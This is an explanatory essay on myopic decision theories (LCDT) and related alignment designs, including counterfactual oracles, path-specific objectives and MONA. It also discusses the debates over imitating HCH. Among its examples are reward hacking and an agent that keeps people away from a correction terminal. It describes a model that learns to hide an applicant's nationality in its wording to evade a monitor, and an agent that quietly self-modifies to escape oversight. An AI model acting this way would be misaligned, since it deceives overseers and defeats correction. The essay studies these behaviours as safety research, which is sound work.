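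In the discussion of the buttons, the proposers' side admitted that LCDT is meant to reveal bad incentives, not to solve this. What developers should do after finding such an incentive remains a separate problem. Collman accepted that LCDT would probably prevent deception, but he couldn't see how anyone would find an LCDT system that consistently did the right thing in training. He also still suspected that the training itself might be dangerous.

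### Would a capable reasoner restore the links?

A system might also stop acting as if the links were cut. The commenter who doubted that LCDT would survive in a very intelligent system imagined such a system learning from what happened when other agents acted. The system assumes that it can't influence people. But it has seen that when agents much like itself did X, people did Y 90% of the time, so it values X as though Y would follow with probability 0.9. The commenter compared this to someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem because people who do so tend to get the million, even though she can't see how her choice could affect what's in the box.

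In the earlier door example, this reasoning would restore the values of 8 for asking and 1 for silence, so the agent would again have a reason to lie. The reply was that such a system would not be implementing LCDT properly, since a true LCDT agent plans with a model that omits what it has learned about its influence. This answers the commenter if the cut is a fixed step in the system's program, but it is less reassuring if training has only produced a system that usually behaves as though it took that step.

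Hubinger argued that showing that an LCDT agent would stop using LCDT requires finding a case in which LCDT itself recommends the change. He thought the agent's indifference to self-modification ruled out any such case.

But the disk-space example suggests such a case. A program that doesn't search for links and cut them may be shorter. If switching to it frees disk space worth 0.01 and takes effort worth less than that, an LCDT agent switches, for the same reason that it was willing to delete itself. It then has a CDT agent's reasons to behave well until its release, so unless the developers noticed the change to the program, the agent's later behavior could fail to reveal the fault.

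Shimi and Hubinger hoped an overseer might eventually be able to check whether a system decides as LCDT requires and whether its labelled causal model is acceptable. They thought this would first require a version of the theory that handled the labels properly. An overseer who repeated the check often enough could catch the switch. The check could also reject a system that was myopic in a different way from LCDT.

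### A belief or an aim

The cut's stability also depends on how the cut is interpreted. On one reading, it is a false belief that the agent can't influence anyone. A commenter compared this to the smoking lesion problem, which has the same structure as the problem about the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent that pets the kitten treats whether it is infected as already settled. Similarly, an LCDT agent might expect the man to stop flying his kite after the agent burns it, but treat this as bound to happen anyway.

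The difference is that petting a kitten doesn't infect anyone, while burning a kite does stop its owner from flying it. An agent that held the false belief would keep seeing evidence against it. At the door, for example, it expects 5 from keeping silent but gets 1 on average. A capable reasoner should eventually ask why its predictions are so poor.

Hubinger preferred the other reading, in which the agent knows about its influence but doesn't care about it. The agent is then like a judge who has heard a confession she must legally disregard. She still knows what the defendant said, and learning more about the case won't show her that disregarding it was a mistake.

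The mathematics allows this reading. If we treat the value that LCDT assigns to each action, EU_L(a), as the utility of performing that action, then a CDT agent with this utility function and entirely accurate beliefs makes the same choices as the LCDT agent. In the first kite diagram, this CDT agent assigns 9.5 to burning the kite and 9 to the remark. It does not believe that the kite is both burnt and flying, and its model has no missing link for it to discover.

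Evidence can correct a false belief, but it doesn't give an agent a reason to abandon an aim. So if the cut is an aim, a system could become much better at understanding people without becoming more inclined to manipulate them. It would not become more considerate either, and would burn the kite even though it knew this would leave the man with nothing to fly.

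## Related designs that remove the incentive to influence people

An LCDT agent ignores everything its action does to other people's choices, including the effects its designers want. Other researchers have looked for ways to remove an agent's reasons to manipulate people without giving up as much. Their designs differ from LCDT in what they cut, what the agent can still predict correctly, and whether someone has to label which parts of the model are agents.

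### Instrumental control incentives

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can influence that variable and gains utility by doing so. Everitt and colleagues make this exact by comparing two expected utilities. In both, the agent follows its best policy. In one of them, the variable X alone takes the value it would have had if the agent had done something else, d. The agent has the incentive if, whichever best policy it follows,

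E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

In the door example with only two options, asking is best and worth 8. If the person responded as she does to silence, and the 1 for asking were still subtracted, the agent would get 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. A CDT agent therefore has the incentive to influence her choice. In LCDT's planning model, with a prior of one half, silence is best and worth 5. It would still be worth 5 if she responded as she would to a request, because she responds the same way to both in that model, so an LCDT agent does not have the incentive.

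Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. No choice of probabilities can produce the incentive without such a chain. A chain makes the incentive possible, but the diagram does not show whether the agent has it or how strong it is. LCDT breaks every chain from the agent's action to another decision, so if the labels are right, its planning model allows no such incentive on anyone else's choice.

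In the recommender example, the posts affect the user's later opinions, which in turn affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. The posts can't affect the user's original opinions, so the system has no incentive to change those, even though they also affect the clicks.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The predictions come from a separate model of the user's original preferences, so changing the user's mind no longer increases the reward. But if that model is trained on data from users whose opinions earlier posts have already shifted, its predictions will include the shift. One remedy is to train it on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

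An example with invented numbers shows what this design keeps that LCDT loses. Suppose the system shows a user either gardening posts or angry posts for two days. Gardening posts get 0.5 clicks a day. Angry posts get 0.3 clicks on the first day, but they make the user angrier, so they get 0.9 on the second.

| How the system values the posts | Gardening | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| Real clicks | 1.0 | 1.2 |
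| Predicted clicks, from the user's original opinions | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| LCDT with a prior of one half | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A click is the user's own choice, so an LCDT system cuts the link from posts to clicks and has no incentive to choose one kind of post over another. The redesigned system, by contrast, still tries to show people what they like. It can also still predict that angry posts make people angry, because the redesign changes its reward but not its model of the user. Designers don't have to decide which variables are agents, but they do have to recognize that users' opinions need protecting.

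### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this kind of redesign into a general method. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what one wants for it and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example. The agent then values each action as if it had no effect along any path through the delicate part:

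EU_PS(a) = E[U(a, Z(ā))]

Here Z(ā) is the delicate part as it would be if the agent took a default action ā, and U(a, Z(ā)) is the utility of doing a while the delicate part stays that way. If the agent has later decisions to make, the calculation assumes a fixed policy for them. When the delicate part is one person's choice h, the formula becomes

EU_PS(a) = Σ P(h | do(ā)) × U(a, h)

LCDT uses Q(h), an average over its prior, in place of this formula's P(h | do(ā)). The two are equal in this simple case if the prior gives the default action a probability of 1. But an LCDT prior is meant to describe what the agent will do, while a designer can choose a default action because it is harmless, even if the agent is unlikely to take it. Farquhar and colleagues require that the default not depend on the agent's current policy, because otherwise the usual guarantees that training will converge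 would fail.

A single default also determines how several people respond. The two piano movers would both follow the default signal and step the same way, so the agent would not waste padding on them.

Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to estimate the delicate part:

- Simulate what would happen if a trusted policy were in charge.
- Use a rule for how the delicate part normally changes.
- Assume that it stays as it is now.

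The simulation is the most principled of these, but it requires a good model of the whole system. Experiments alone can't determine effects more than one time step ahead, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

#### The ice cream and the river

The first experiment uses a small simulated world in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route always gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing in it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward by itself.

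An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way, scoring a total of 10. If the person's position is marked as delicate and fixed at "on the path", the short way appears blocked whatever the agent does, so the agent takes the long way and scores 1.

The agent still responds to what it finds. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way. Its average reward rose to 1.43. On a second score, which subtracted 11 for each push, it averaged 0.9, while the ordinary agent got −1.

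LCDT might not protect this person. Suppose the agent expects its later self to take the short way with probability s and the long way otherwise. The agent cuts the link from the push to that later decision, but keeps the link from the push to the cleared path because no decision lies between them. Pushing is then worth 10s + (1 − s) = 1 + 9s, while taking the long way now is worth 1. The agent therefore pushes if it gives its later self any chance of taking the short way.

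#### Influence without an incentive

The second experiment simulates recommender systems with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who click come back more often. Farquhar and colleagues marked the users' preferences as delicate but left their loyalty unprotected, reasoning that a good service may fairly try to build loyalty.

All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and no appreciable effect on how loyalty changed. They added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted, as they did even when a system recommended articles at random. An accurate system made them drift faster because it showed people the same topics more often.

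Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that an agent with no reason to influence it is unlikely to harm it by accident. They know of no general way to prove this. The LCDT robot that blocks a warning lamp to save a little energy fails in the same way, because its effect on people causes harm it didn't aim for.

The burnt kite is also still a problem. Suppose the man's steering is delicate, his kite isn't, and the default is the remark about the weather. When the agent considers burning the kite, it expects him to steer anyway. In the first kite diagram, this makes burning worth 10.5 and the remark 10. If the designer marks the kite as delicate too, the agent's predictions about the kite and the man agree, but the agent ignores the damage a fire would do to the kite.

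### Counterfactual planning and counterfactual oracles

A designer can alter an agent's planning model in many other ways. Holtman calls the general approach counterfactual planning, and LCDT is one instance of it. His main concern is that a very powerful system could perfectly achieve a goal that people specified slightly wrong, with harmful side effects. He uses altered models to design an emergency stop button, an interlock meant to stop an agent before it improves itself explosively, and a terminal through which people can correct a running agent's reward function.

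An agent whose reward function people can change by typing at a terminal is a good case for comparison with LCDT. Suppose the agent expects 100 units of utility by its present goal if nobody corrects it and 60 if somebody does, and that keeping people away from the terminal uses up 5 units. If it plans with an accurate model, it expects 95 from keeping people away and 60 from leaving them alone, so it keeps them away. One possible change is to have it plan with a model in which nothing typed at the terminal changes the reward function. It then expects 100 from leaving people alone and 95 from keeping them away, so it leaves them alone.

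This design cuts a causal link that comes after people's actions, so the agent can still predict exactly who will come to the terminal and what they will type. The designer has to identify the terminal but not the agents. A commenter on the LCDT post suggested that counterfactual planners imagine a world that is false but coherent, whereas an LCDT agent's imagined world contradicts itself. That seems right for the terminal, where the altered model contains no contradiction like a man steering a kite that has already burnt, but whether the imagined world is coherent depends on what the designer alters. A planning model can also include situations in which misleading an opponent helps the agent, so counterfactual planning does not rule out deception in general.

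Holtman also designs a counterfactual oracle, a system that only answers questions and chooses each answer as if nobody would read it. If a newspaper prints the answer and its readers act on it, LCDT cuts the link from the printed page to the readers' decisions, while the counterfactual oracle cuts the first link, from the answer to the page.

The difference matters when a prediction can make itself come true. Suppose the system must predict whether a bank will fail this month and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. The bank fails with probability 0.2 if nobody reads the prediction, 0.99 if people read that it will fail, and 0.1 if they read that it will survive.

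- **CDT** values predicting failure at 0.99 and predicting survival at 0.9, so it predicts failure and causes a run on the bank.
- **The counterfactual oracle** values predicting failure at 0.2 and survival at 0.8, so it predicts survival.
- **LCDT** with prior probability q of predicting failure expects the bank to fail with probability 0.1 + 0.89q, whatever it says. It predicts failure if q is above about 0.45.

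An LCDT system that is sure it will predict failure does predict failure, and the bank then usually fails. Likewise, a system that is sure it will predict survival does so, and the bank usually survives, so both systems have accurate priors. LCDT removes the system's reason to start a bank run, but the system can still start one.

The counterfactual oracle needs no agent labels, only a known channel through which its answers reach people. Its predictions are about a world in which nobody has its answer, and its designers can create that situation by sealing one answer in a hundred and having software score it against what happens. But because the oracle predicts only that situation, it can't predict how well its own plan would work if people read and followed it.

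### Approval without long-term planning

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) changes how training rewards an agent's actions, but not how the agent models people. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected future rewards. A system trained this way can learn to do something now because it will make a later score easier to get. MONA instead looks for the action that maximises

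r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where s is the situation, r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

In the door example, suppose speaking reduces the agent's reward by 1, and an overseer estimates the value of the consequences at 9 for asking, 1 for silence and −20 for the lie about the parcel. The totals are 8, 1 and −21, so training favours asking because the overseer can see why the request is useful.

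LCDT loses this human approval, as the approval test problems showed. MONA keeps the link from the action to the overseer's judgement and drops the later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under MONA has control incentives on the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and the approval, but not on any later states or rewards.

An agent rewarded for approval also has an incentive to mislead the approver. If the overseer believed there was a parcel, she might estimate the lie at 9.9, and it would beat the honest request by 8.9 to 8. MONA removes a reason to prepare a deception over many steps, but the agent can still have a reason to deceive the overseer in a single step. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for her to judge.

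| Design | What it cuts | What the agent can still predict correctly | What designers must label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCDT | The last link from the action to each other agent's decision | Effects that do not pass through another agent | Every other agent's decisions |
| Reward for predicted clicks | The link from changed opinions to the reward | Everything, including the change in opinions | The opinions |
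| Path-specific objectives | The action's influence on the delicate part | Effects that avoid the delicate part | The delicate part |
| Counterfactual planning | Whatever the designer alters | Everything that does not depend on the alteration | Depends on the alteration |
| Counterfactual oracle | The link from the answer to its readers | What happens if nobody reads the answer | The output channel |
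| MONA | The influence of later rewards on training | Everything, including the approver's response | No agents, but the limits of each step |

MONA can also do better than imitation, the main use LCDT's proposers had in mind. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval measures how well an expert could carry on after each action, the best policy under MONA gets at least as much reward as the expert. It can exceed the expert by choosing a better next step, while a perfect imitator only equals the expert.

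### Testing MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both the same rewards. In the first two, they trained Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks.

In the programming environment, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, so a nearly empty program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better. Farquhar and colleagues prompted the model to be a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They believe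 this prompt affected its learning in subtle ways.

In the loan environment, the model rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded answer, while the applicant's finances matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The MONA model and the ordinarily trained model both learned to avoid the penalty, but the latter also learned to hide the nationality in its wording, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model still scored about as well as one can without using nationality.

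The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in, but the agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera with a box. Agents learned this trick under ordinary training but not under MONA. When the researchers let the MONA agent plan further ahead, it used the trick again. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task well, though it could often still do the task well without cheating.

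The approval must not depend on outcomes, because an overseer who approves whatever turned out to work brings back the incentives of ordinary training. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the rewritten text. The model again learned to hide the nationality in its tone, this time for the fixed copy to pick up.

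MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise, such as AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts. Partly for that reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. Developers could probably still detect and correct cheating by those systems. MONA also does not guarantee that a system won't plan ahead, because a model could have picked up long-term aims before this training began.

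Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data released with the original paper and found a clear contrast for agents that used neural networks:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These figures come from the original runs, so they are not an independent repetition. Heath also ran new experiments in which simple learned classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best reported run with calibrated classifiers showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the learned approval works. Heath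 trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. With longer training, the agents might learn the task or learn to block the camera.

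## Imitating an agent without trying to influence it

An LCDT agent has no reason to ask anyone to open a door, but it can still work out how HCH would answer and give the same answer. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger base their argument that the theory is useful on this kind of imitation, which was also the problem that started their work.

### The diagram for imitating HCH

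Suppose somebody asks whether a bridge is safe. The diagram starts with a node for the question, which has arrows to the woman at the head of HCH and to the agent's action. Each person in HCH has one node for the questions she passes on and another for the answer she gives, so arrows can run down to her copies and back up to her without forming a loop. HCH's final answer and the agent's action each have an arrow to a utility node, which is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

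The only arrow out of the agent's action goes to the utility node, so there is nothing to cut. If h is HCH's answer, the agent values an answer a at

EU_L(a) = P(h = a)

exactly as under CDT. If HCH would answer "unsafe" with probability 0.7, "safe" with probability 0.2 and "inspect it again" with probability 0.1, the agent says that the bridge is unsafe.

The utility node is downstream of everyone in HCH, but the agent can still plan to influence it because its action reaches the node without passing through any of them. The same was true of the rewired buttons. One commenter on the post thought LCDT ruled out influence on anything downstream of other agents, but withdrew the point after a reply.

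The designers still have to decide what counts as a match. If the question is how many tonnes the bridge can carry, they might penalise the agent by the square of the difference between its answer and HCH's. If HCH would say 10 or 40 with equal probability, the agent says 25 because that minimises the expected penalty, even though HCH would never say 25.

People will read the agent's answer and may close the bridge. The diagram can include their decisions, but the utility doesn't depend on what they do, so a CDT agent has no reason to influence them either. For a single question, the goal of matching HCH is enough to remove that reason without LCDT. The choice between CDT and LCDT starts to matter when the agent can alter its own model of HCH, as in the test problem with self-modification, or when it answers one question after another.

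Suppose that if the agent says "unsafe", engineers will ask ten difficult questions, and the agent will match HCH on half of them. If it says "safe", they will ask ten routine questions, and it will match HCH on 90% of them. A CDT agent values "unsafe" at 0.7 + 5 = 5.7 and "safe" at 0.2 + 9 = 9.2, so it calls the bridge safe. An LCDT agent cuts the link from its answer to what the engineers ask next, so it assigns the later questions the same value whatever it says now, and "unsafe" is better by 0.5.

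A discount factor of zero would have the same effect here. Mark Xu and Hubinger observe in *Open Problems in Myopia* that an imitator with this discount factor never imitates badly now to make imitation easier later. They add that any imperfect imitation of a safe human could be unsafe.

### Whose aims?

A historian who works out what Napoleon would have ordered at Waterloo if it hadn't rained has to think hard about how to win the battle, but she doesn't need to want him to win. If she concludes that he would have given a foolish order, she reports it.

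An LCDT agent imitating HCH is in the same position. Suppose someone wants a thirty-year plan for flood defences. The agent may have to work out that HCH would buy land now for a dyke to be built in year twelve, which requires reasoning about the dyke. But if it found a flaw in the plan that HCH would miss, it would leave the flaw in, because its only aim is to match HCH.

A commenter thought "myopia" was a poor word for a system that plans thirty years ahead. The reply was that the imitator only works out what HCH would do next, and considers the distant future because HCH would. The commenter also found the alternatives suggested in the reply, "selective myopia" and "agent myopia", misleading.

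Hubinger, writing as evhub (2021), returned to the distinction in November 2021 in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, which sets out a plan for making safe AI with existing machine learning methods. He stressed that the agent's internal reasoning need not be HCH or anything resembling it. The agent could use whatever powerful search and reasoning methods it has, and manage its own effort, as long as it directed all of this at producing the action closest to HCH's.

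Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic about such proposals, endorsed a commenter's summary of his objection. The summary said that if a system's plans reliably bring about particular distant results, something must have reasoned about how to do so, even if the work is divided among short-sighted parts. Hubinger agreed with this premise but claimed that a system can do all of this reasoning without wanting the results.

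The commenter, TekhneMakre, replied that the claim was logically possible but very unnatural, because an imitator of a far-sighted planner already contains everything it needs to pursue distant goals, and a small change could make it pursue one of its own. Hubinger answered that LCDT shows what a system that only imitates would look like, and that the hard part is getting training to produce one. The example of the historian supports Hubinger a little, because people can think through plans they don't share, but she wasn't produced, as a trained model is, by adjusting billions of numbers until her answers came out right.

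### Copying a deceiver

If HCH would deceive the person asking, an accurate imitation of it will deceive her too. The commenter dxu, who was trying to speak for Yudkowsky, argued that an imitation too crude to copy the deception has probably also lost the planning ability that made HCH worth imitating, since deception and useful planning come from the same kind of reasoning.

Hubinger called the first half obviously true. His solution was to imitate an honest process. He said developers can't simply run that process themselves because processes like HCH need far too much computation. The agent's job is to find the same answer with less computation.

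This makes the safety of the arrangement depend on whether HCH is honest, which the proposers did not treat as settled. In the comments on the LCDT post, one commenter said that Hubinger would consider HCH a suitable process to imitate, but was less convinced himself or herself. Joe Collman thought that most of the problems, especially deception, had moved into the simulation. He saw no reason why an honest simulation should be easier to find than an honest agent.

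Shimi and Hubinger expected some benefit even if the imitated process deceives. The imitator has no motive of its own to hide how it arrived at an answer, so it wouldn't try to mislead developers who examine it. Some researchers describe language models as systems that can imitate many processes. Developers could switch such a system from one process to another and compare the results, whereas a deceptive agent posing as an imitator might tamper with the comparison. Developers can use these benefits only if they can understand what they find inside the system.

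One could instead infer what HCH wants and build an agent to pursue it. According to the reply in the comments, such an agent would probably exploit any mistake in the inferred goal, whereas an imitator gains nothing from an outcome HCH wouldn't have chosen.

Hubinger also suspected that imitating HCH would not be enough for the most demanding tasks. He suggested that the agent could instead output the hypothesis z with the largest value of

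P_HCH(z) × P(data | z)

where P_HCH(z) is how plausible HCH would find z before seeing the data. HCH then only has to judge plausibility, and the agent can find hypotheses that HCH would never have thought of. He considered this safe for a myopic optimiser but not for an ordinary one.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Imitating a process is a kind of prediction, and a prediction can change what it predicts. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) calls predictive systems performative if their predictions steer the world towards some outcomes rather than others. A system whose goal is accuracy may then do better by making the world easier to predict.

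This problem comes up in a proposal from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Recursive forecasting* (April 2026), Arun looks for a way to get long-range forecasts from systems that care only about rewards they receive soon after answering. On 7 August, developers ask such a system what it will say on 7 September about a November election. In September they ask what it will say on 7 October, and in October they ask who will win. They reward each of the first two forecasts for matching the next one, and the last for matching the result. If the system expects its later versions to try to be right, its best strategy each time is to predict the election result.

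Arun warns that this can fail when people act on the forecasts. In one example, several AI companies ask whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules for the next six months. The system predicts that most of them won't. Each company decides it's too risky to be the only slow one, so they all speed up and the forecast comes true.

Some invented numbers show why a forecaster might bring this about. Suppose the companies speed up with probability 0.95 if the published forecast says this is at least 50% likely, and with probability 0.3 otherwise. The forecaster loses the square of its error, a rule that normally makes it best to report one's true probability. Only two forecasts are then correct:

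| Published probability of speeding up | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

A CDT forecaster publishes 0.95 because it can predict a race between the companies more reliably than restraint, not because it wants a race.

An LCDT forecaster cuts the link from its forecast to the companies' decisions. If its prior gives probability q to publishing a figure of at least 0.5, then whatever figure it publishes, it expects the companies to speed up with probability 0.3 + 0.65q, so it publishes that number. It has no reason to steer its readers towards the more predictable outcome.

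As with the bank run, an LCDT forecaster can still cause what it predicts. If q is above about 0.31, the forecast comes out above 0.5 and the companies speed up. If the forecaster keeps revising q to fit its own record, the forecast settles at 0.95 when q starts above that threshold and at 0.30 when q starts below it. If the companies sped up with probability only 0.02 after a reassuring forecast, restraint would be easier to predict and a CDT forecaster would switch to publishing 0.02, but an LCDT forecaster that had been publishing 0.95 would continue to do so.

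The post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a similar effect in an imaginary machine called the Predict-O-Matic. The machine may have no detailed model of itself, only the information that its predictions always seem to come true. From this, it can infer what such a machine would predict and make that prediction. An LCDT forecaster's prior over its own action can have the same effect, although the forecaster never compares what its different forecasts would cause.

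Training can also reintroduce the steering. Suppose developers train many LCDT forecasters with different priors and keep those with the smallest errors. The error is about 0.05 for forecasters that start races and about 0.21 for the others. The developers therefore keep the ones that start races, even though no forecaster chose its prior in order to manipulate anyone.

Arun mentions LCDT models as one possible remedy for self-fulfilling forecasts, but says they have their own problems and would need at least some modification to fit the proposal. One likely problem is accuracy. With q at 0.2, the LCDT forecaster publishes 0.43 when the actual probability is 0.30. The chain of forecasts can still work when the links are cut if nobody reads the forecasts along the way. The August system can't influence the September system, but it can predict it, just as it could predict HCH. If the September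 system reads the August forecast, the August system predicts the September system's response only on average.

Arun expects the problem to become much harder if the system also acts in the world between forecasts. LCDT wouldn't help much with that. Suppose the system has predicted that a server will fail this week and can later switch the server off. Switching it off would make the forecast correct without depending on another agent's decision, so LCDT has no link to cut. The LCDT agent would therefore switch it off unless its utility function also gave it a reason not to.

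### A thin wrapper

The commenter who proposed the rewired buttons also asked what LCDT contributes to an imitator. LCDT's definition allows a causal model with only three nodes: some data, a function that returns HCH's answer, and the agent's action. A neural network that nobody understands could compute the function. The LCDT agent would then just receive the answer "unsafe" from the network and repeat it, as would an agent using almost any other decision theory.

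Suppose the network has its own goals and answers as HCH would on all but one question in 10,000, where it gives an answer that serves those goals. The wrapper passes that answer on, even though the wrapper itself has no motive to deceive.

Shimi and Hubinger had claimed that an LCDT agent imitating HCH should be easier to understand than a network that developers found by searching for something that behaved like HCH. The reply to the commenter defended this claim by arguing that, to predict people well enough to be useful, the agent would probably have to break each human down into parts instead of treating them as one probability distribution. Developers would then know which part of the diagram represented each human, and the arrows would show what depended on what. A neural network, by contrast, can spread the same knowledge across all its connections.

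The commenter agreed that this was plausible but doubted that LCDT was the reason. Most of what predicts a particular woman may be knowledge about people in general, which a learned model could store anywhere. A learned causal diagram might also be as hard to follow as a neural network. Another weakness of the defence is that LCDT needs agent labels, which are easiest to lose in a model that breaks a person into parts.

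The objection works against the claim about understanding, which depends on how readable the causal model is and hardly at all on the rule for choosing actions. It is less decisive against LCDT as a whole, because Hubinger thought the theory mattered mainly for choosing how to simulate HCH efficiently, and a three-node model leaves those choices out.

### Where the model of HCH comes from

The wrapper objection leads to a more basic one. If developers already have a good model of HCH that they can run, they can read the answer from it without an LCDT agent. If they don't, something has to learn the model.

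The agent could try to learn this through its own decisions, such as which conversations to study. But it sees little point in doing so, for the same reason it won't read a manual.

Alternatively, a training process could build the model from outside. That fits the theory's separation between learning and deciding, but LCDT's guarantee then covers only what the agent does with the model, not what training put into it, which is where most of the system's ability would come from.

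The training process also has only what is known about one human to learn from, and no answers from HCH. Koen Holtman was among those who worried about compounding errors. In the earlier example with ten copies each and three rounds, a model of the human that errs once in 1,000 answers gets all 1,111 people's answers right only about 33% of the time. Some mistakes won't spoil the final answer, since a person can notice that two of her copies disagree.

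Collman was less worried about this, provided the model included an accurate estimate of its own unreliability. The uncertainty would then grow from round to round, and the agent would report its final answer with little confidence, whereas a model with no allowance for error would give the same answer with complete confidence.

### Specifying and training an LCDT agent

Even with a good model of HCH, developers need a system that actually uses it as LCDT prescribes. Hubinger argued that LCDT at least shows how complex such a system is to specify, by reducing "the complexity of specifying myopia to the complexity of specifying agency".

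One can measure complexity by the length of the shortest description, in bits. To describe LCDT, one needs a description of what an agent is, plus instructions for finding the paths, cutting the links and then applying CDT. So

K(LCDT) ≤ K(agent) + c

where K is the length of the description and c is the length of the extra instructions. Hubinger thinks of training as a process that favours systems with short descriptions. If each additional bit halves a system's chance of turning up, 20 additional bits make it about a million times less likely.

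The inequality means that LCDT isn't much more complicated than the concept of an agent, but disputes over how to define agents suggest that this concept may not be simple. A system that already uses the concept to predict people might need only a few more bits to refer to it. Hubinger thought LCDT added too much complexity. He expected a better myopic agent to look rather different, caring only about the action it outputs across a fixed boundary between itself and the world. He treated LCDT as evidence that agents of this general kind are possible.

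Richard Ngo asked why training a system to imitate HCH wouldn't just give it HCH's long-term goals. The system would have to plan as HCH does anyway, and an imitator would give the same answers in training as a system with HCH's goals. They would differ over the flaw in the flood plan, which an imitator would leave in and a system aiming to keep the city dry would correct. Hubinger agreed that simply rewarding good imitation would most likely produce a system with some other goal that happened to fit.

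His plan was therefore more elaborate:

1. Describe a simple class of systems that can do useful work and never deceive.
2. Find a way to check whether a system that isn't deceptive belongs to the class.
3. Find a training procedure that never takes a system out of the class.
4. Use the check very early in training, before the system is able to deceive anyone, to get a first member of the class.
5. Train that system with the procedure from step 3 until it is capable enough.
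6. Test it on many examples and retrain it, again with the procedure from step 3, until it behaves well.

LCDT belongs to the first step. Yudkowsky thought the plan failed at this step, and compared discussing the later steps to the mice in the fable discussing what they will do after someone puts a bell on the cat. Hubinger expected the first step to be among the easiest and the second to be the hardest.

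The third step has to be extremely reliable. If each update to the system has a one-in-a-million chance of taking it out of the class, it stays in the class through a million updates only about 37% of the time. Repeating the check could catch a system soon after it left the class. But Hubinger's plan doesn't require the check to work on a system that is already deceptive, so developers would have to catch the system before it became deceptive.

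In a comment on this plan, Collman said he still believed that LCDT removes the incentives it targets, but expected it "to be too broken to do anything useful". He couldn't see how an LCDT agent could simulate HCH without creating other agents inside the simulation, whose behaviour it would then predict badly.

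## Whether an agent's choices can be computed without running an agent

Collman had raised this worry in the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. An agent that imitates HCH has to build a simulation and adjust it until it works. If LCDT cut the links to agents inside the simulation, the imitator would misjudge the effects of its adjustments. He thought it was impossible, almost by definition, to avoid agents altogether. He argued that if a perfectly accurate simulation of HCH doesn't count as an agent, the test for agents must be missing some.

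Hubinger conceded that this was a real concern, but he thought the problem came only from instantiating an agent, not from simulating one. He said an LCDT agent would try to simulate others "exclusively via non-agentic means". He thought this might even be an advantage, because it seemed much safer than running agents inside the system, but he admitted that there might be no efficient way to simulate agents this way.

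A computation is non-agentic if neither it nor any part of it is an agent under the definition in use. Much of the disagreement is about which definition to use, but how much computation the possible methods require matters too.

### Four substitutes for running a person

Suppose the woman at the head of HCH answers yes or no to typed questions of 20 characters. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, each character takes 5 bits, so a question such as "Is this bridge safe?" takes 100 bits.

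The crudest substitute for her is a lookup table with an answer for every possible question. It needs 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and most of the questions would be gibberish. A machine that filled in a billion entries a second would take about 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Reading an answer from the table doesn't involve an agent, but if the builder gets the answers by running a simulated woman, he instantiates her once for every entry, which defeats the purpose of the table.

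Predicting her choices from a statistical regularity takes far less computation. If she has condemned every bridge she has seen with a crack wider than 5 millimetres, a one-line rule predicts her next verdict on such a bridge, and nobody would call the rule an agent. The rule fails when a bridge has no cracks but an unfamiliar design, or when she would notice that the inspector's figures look invented. People would most want to consult HCH in those cases, and there are no past answers from HCH from which to find a rule.

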